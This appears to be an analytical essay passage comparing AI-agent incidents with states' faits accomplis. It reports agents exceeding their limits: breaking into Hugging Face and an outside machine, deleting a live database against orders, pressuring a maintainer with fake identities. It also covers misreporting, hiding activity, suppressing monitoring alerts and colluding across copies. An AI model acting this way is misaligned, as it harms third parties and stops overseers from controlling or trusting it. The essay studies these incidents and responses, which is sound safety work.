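Hugging Face's response was mostly local, while OpenAI's went further. OpenAI stopped all use of the internal model responsible for most of the activity, including by its own researchers. It also isolated its test environments more strictly, restricted internet access and increased monitoring. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not withdraw this model, and METR's investigators used it in August to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI may have treated it differently because it played a smaller part in the attack, but withdrawing a widely used model would also have been much more costly.

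The widest response came from California, whose government had lost nothing itself. On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reported that Bonta argued the break-in "was entirely foreseeable". The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay penalties.

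Repeated incidents are central to the state's case. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* quotes Bonta calling the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents". That figure comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state and is not a count of successful attacks. The penalties are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but an order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more than the penalties.

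OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had found, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

#### Whether the agents weighed the reply

METR found almost nothing in the agents' reasoning that resembled a challenger's bet that its adversary will accept a fait accompli. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

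The agents often thought about getting past automated checks, but very rarely about people discovering them. One agent came closest to a challenger's calculation when it considered keeping a method to itself for a while, partly in case the service fixed the flaw, which would have been a local reply. METR described no agent considering whether the attack might lead OpenAI to withdraw the model or a state to sue.

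Some agents held back for other reasons. One refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines but decided against it on ethical grounds, although it kept exploring. A third vetoed another agent's plan to email a researcher for access to data, and that agent dropped the plan.

METR acknowledged a weakness in this evidence. The investigators had six days and a huge volume of material, so they relied on AI models to read most of it, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. The investigators could have missed agents that thought about how humans would respond, and agents may have considered things they did not write down.

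### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

AISI tests whether AI models could carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Nine of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times in all, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

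In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to an open-source project, then used fake identities it had created to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. This was not quite a fait accompli, because the code could enter the project only with the maintainer's approval.

When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It was responding to the people obstructing it, but AISI's account gives no sign that the agent considered what AISI might do.

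AISI's response was much broader than the maintainer's. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run, including those in which agents were following instructions. It also disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. It then worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left behind, and began restricting internet access in this kind of test.

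AISI replied this way despite finding no resulting harm in the real world. The worked example can explain why, since AISI had good reason to fear that other runs would do the same or worse. The incident also helped the case for regulation. According to Forkast, Representative Ted Lieu said AISI's findings made it more urgent to pass the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill he sponsors in the US Congress.

#### What the replays found

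In October, AISI (2026) examined the incident as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended and respect the limits it had been given. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the model back into simulated versions of the test. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed a similar but weaker pattern.

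The researchers also edited the notes the model was working from, to make clear that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the original run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

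These replays varied what the model knew about the victim. Researchers could use the same method to vary the response it expects, for example by telling some copies that the institute would end every run after any attack. If those copies attacked less often, that would be the first good evidence that the prospect of a wide response restrains an agent.

### Two destructive mistakes

Some unauthorised acts by agents are much more ordinary. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a technology investor who was trying it out, after he had told it to make no more changes. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit apologised. Even though Lemkin had his data back, the company began separating test databases from live ones for all its customers, because the same thing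 could have happened to them.

The agent gained nothing from the deletion, so it had nothing to hold. A state can also make a mistake, as when a patrol crosses a border by accident, but it can apologise and withdraw. An agent may not detect that it has done anything wrong, and its account of what happened may be false.

An Anthropic model made a more serious mistake in January 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the practice system it was meant to attack, which made its task impossible. It tried to quit eight times, but the set-up prevented it. It then found an outside organisation's machine, mistook it for part of the exercise and broke in. It viewed one person's private information and changed the machine's settings.

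The model considered in only about 1% of its reasoning steps that the machine might belong to someone unconnected with the test. When Anthropic questioned it later, it never identified the owner as an unrelated third party. Anthropic was less worried by this case than by three others it had disclosed, partly because the model had tried to stop. Anthropic attributed all four cases to misconfigured tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did.

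Anthropic disclosed the January attack more than six months after it happened. A change can stay in place for a long time because nobody notices it, but the owner has not then accepted it, as a fait accompli requires. States rarely face this problem, because a garrison on an island is hard to overlook.

### Error, strategy and convenient beliefs

Neither the Replit agent nor Opus 4.6 appears to have known that it lacked consent, or to have expected anyone to let the matter go. Many of OpenAI's agents knew that they lacked consent but showed little interest in how people would respond.

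Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It often reasoned that its targets were simulated, with justifications AISI judged invalid. A merely confused model should sometimes have made the opposite mistake, but according to The Indian Express, AISI never saw it give an invalid justification for thinking its targets were real. AISI called this motivated reasoning because the mistakes consistently allowed the model to continue with its task.

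Argentina's government made a similar mistake over the Falklands. Like Mythos 5, it held a belief that made its action look safer than it was, and evidence against that belief had little effect. The similarity is suggestive, but Argentina misjudged how Britain would respond, while Mythos 5 misjudged whether there was a real person to respond.

### Whom a wide reply can influence

If agents rarely think about wide replies, the threat of one is unlikely to deter them. Companies, however, do think about lawsuits, regulation and losing customers. In its suit, California is seeking changes to OpenAI's business practices, and a kill-switch law would also bind developers. This suggests that a developer is in roughly the position of a government whose officer has seized territory without orders, since the threat matters more to the government than to the officer.

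A developer might blame a faulty model and retire it, just as such a government can disown the officer. Bonta's argument that the break-in was foreseeable would make that defence harder, because it places the fault in OpenAI's decision to test such a model without better safeguards. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and security executive quoted by SC Media, warned that companies could also face criminal cases if victims file complaints.

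The incidents fit the claim that people widen their reply because they fear repetition, but are weak evidence for it. All of them became public, partly because someone replied widely, whereas nobody writes a report when a user quietly restores a file that an agent overwrote. Investigators also worried about how much worse the same behaviour could have been, and that concern would justify a strong reply even to an act that was unlikely to recur.

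### Where the comparison breaks down

An operator has more power over an AI agent than any defender has over a state. The operator can end the agent's run, remove its tools, read much of its reasoning and replay its decisions. When Hugging Face revoked access, some of the remaining agents told the others or waited, and METR described no attempt at revenge. Withdrawing an agent's access carries little of the risk of retaliation or general war that comes with widening a conflict between states.

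An operator's power over its agents is still incomplete. By 13 July OpenAI's agents had administrator credentials for the company's own package store. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint also cites an October report by OpenAI that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

Stopping one copy of a model is less useful when many copies act together. A government that loses a war remembers it, but a new copy of a model has no information about what happened to earlier copies unless someone retrains the model or leaves it a record. The agents that built the second message board had not learned anything from the loss of the first. Records can also spread the behaviour, as Vaid found when agents copied a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. In the AISI incident, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions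 for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

Threatening to end a single agent's run may also be pointless if the agent is willing to end it for the group. Some of OpenAI's agents volunteered for experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. Others needed persuading, and one hesitated to give up its remaining budget before it apparently agreed.

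Speed also makes it harder to tell whether an act has been accepted. In METR's data, the share of agents on the message board that were taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours of one agent finding a way in. A government that loses an island usually has days or weeks to decide what to do, but the people responsible for an agent may leave its act in place because they have not seen it yet. Detection does not always bring a quick response. California alleges that in September OpenAI noticed within minutes that another agent had left its test environment, but that the run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened.

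An agent can also do something irreversible in seconds, such as sending a private document to a stranger. States can act irreversibly too, but a later settlement can at least return seized land. When an agent's act is irreversible, the owner no longer has the middle option of reversing it and must either accept the loss or reply more widely. In the worked example, withdrawal is then worth +6 if the owner expects 20 hours of repeats and −4 if the owner expects 10.

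Stopping an entire model can harm many people who had nothing to do with the incident. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over national security concerns, and Anthropic had to suspend access to both. According to Kumari, the government lifted the restrictions by the end of the month. Fable 5 was then cleared for wider release, while Mythos 5 returned only to a limited group of approved organisations. The controls came before the AISI incident, but they show that a government can cut off everyone's access to a model at once.

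The more people rely on a model, the harder it is to believe a threat to withdraw it over a minor offence. Threats of massive retaliation against small seizures of territory were hard to believe in the same way. Operators can avoid the problem by preparing narrower responses in advance, such as removing one permission or stopping only the copies doing one kind of work.

### The case for ordinary accident analysis

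Critics can argue that the comparison adds an adversary to events that engineers can already explain. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when AISI had given them internet access and turned off the filters. In an earlier incident, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems downloaded. According to Forkast, Anthropic described that incident as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

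The causes investigators identified support this view. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks and a shared store that did not keep the agents apart. Faulty instructions led some of AISI's agents to believe they could succeed only by going outside the test. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, and nobody was watching the runs as they happened. AISI proposed the kind of remedies an accident investigator would recommend, including tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

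According to The Decoder, METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the underlying causes of the most serious ones, including the "motives" behind the behaviour and how training produced them. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot. A commenter's simpler explanation was that a system trying very hard to finish a task will find it useful to communicate, hide information or influence whoever is judging it.

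The models' own tendencies mattered as well as the test conditions. AISI gave seven models the same two versions of the challenge. Mythos 5 went outside the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), while the other five models never did so in 44 combined runs. AISI also saw the behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

Accident analysis can accommodate that finding by treating the model as a faulty component. It explains how these incidents happened better than the theory of faits accomplis does, mainly because that theory assumes the actor is betting on how the defender will respond, and the agents showed little sign of doing so. The comparison with states is more useful for deciding what to do afterward. Once an investigator has found the cause, the owner must still choose between repairing the damage and withdrawing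 the agent's access. That choice depends on how likely the agent is to repeat the action and who would suffer if it stopped working.
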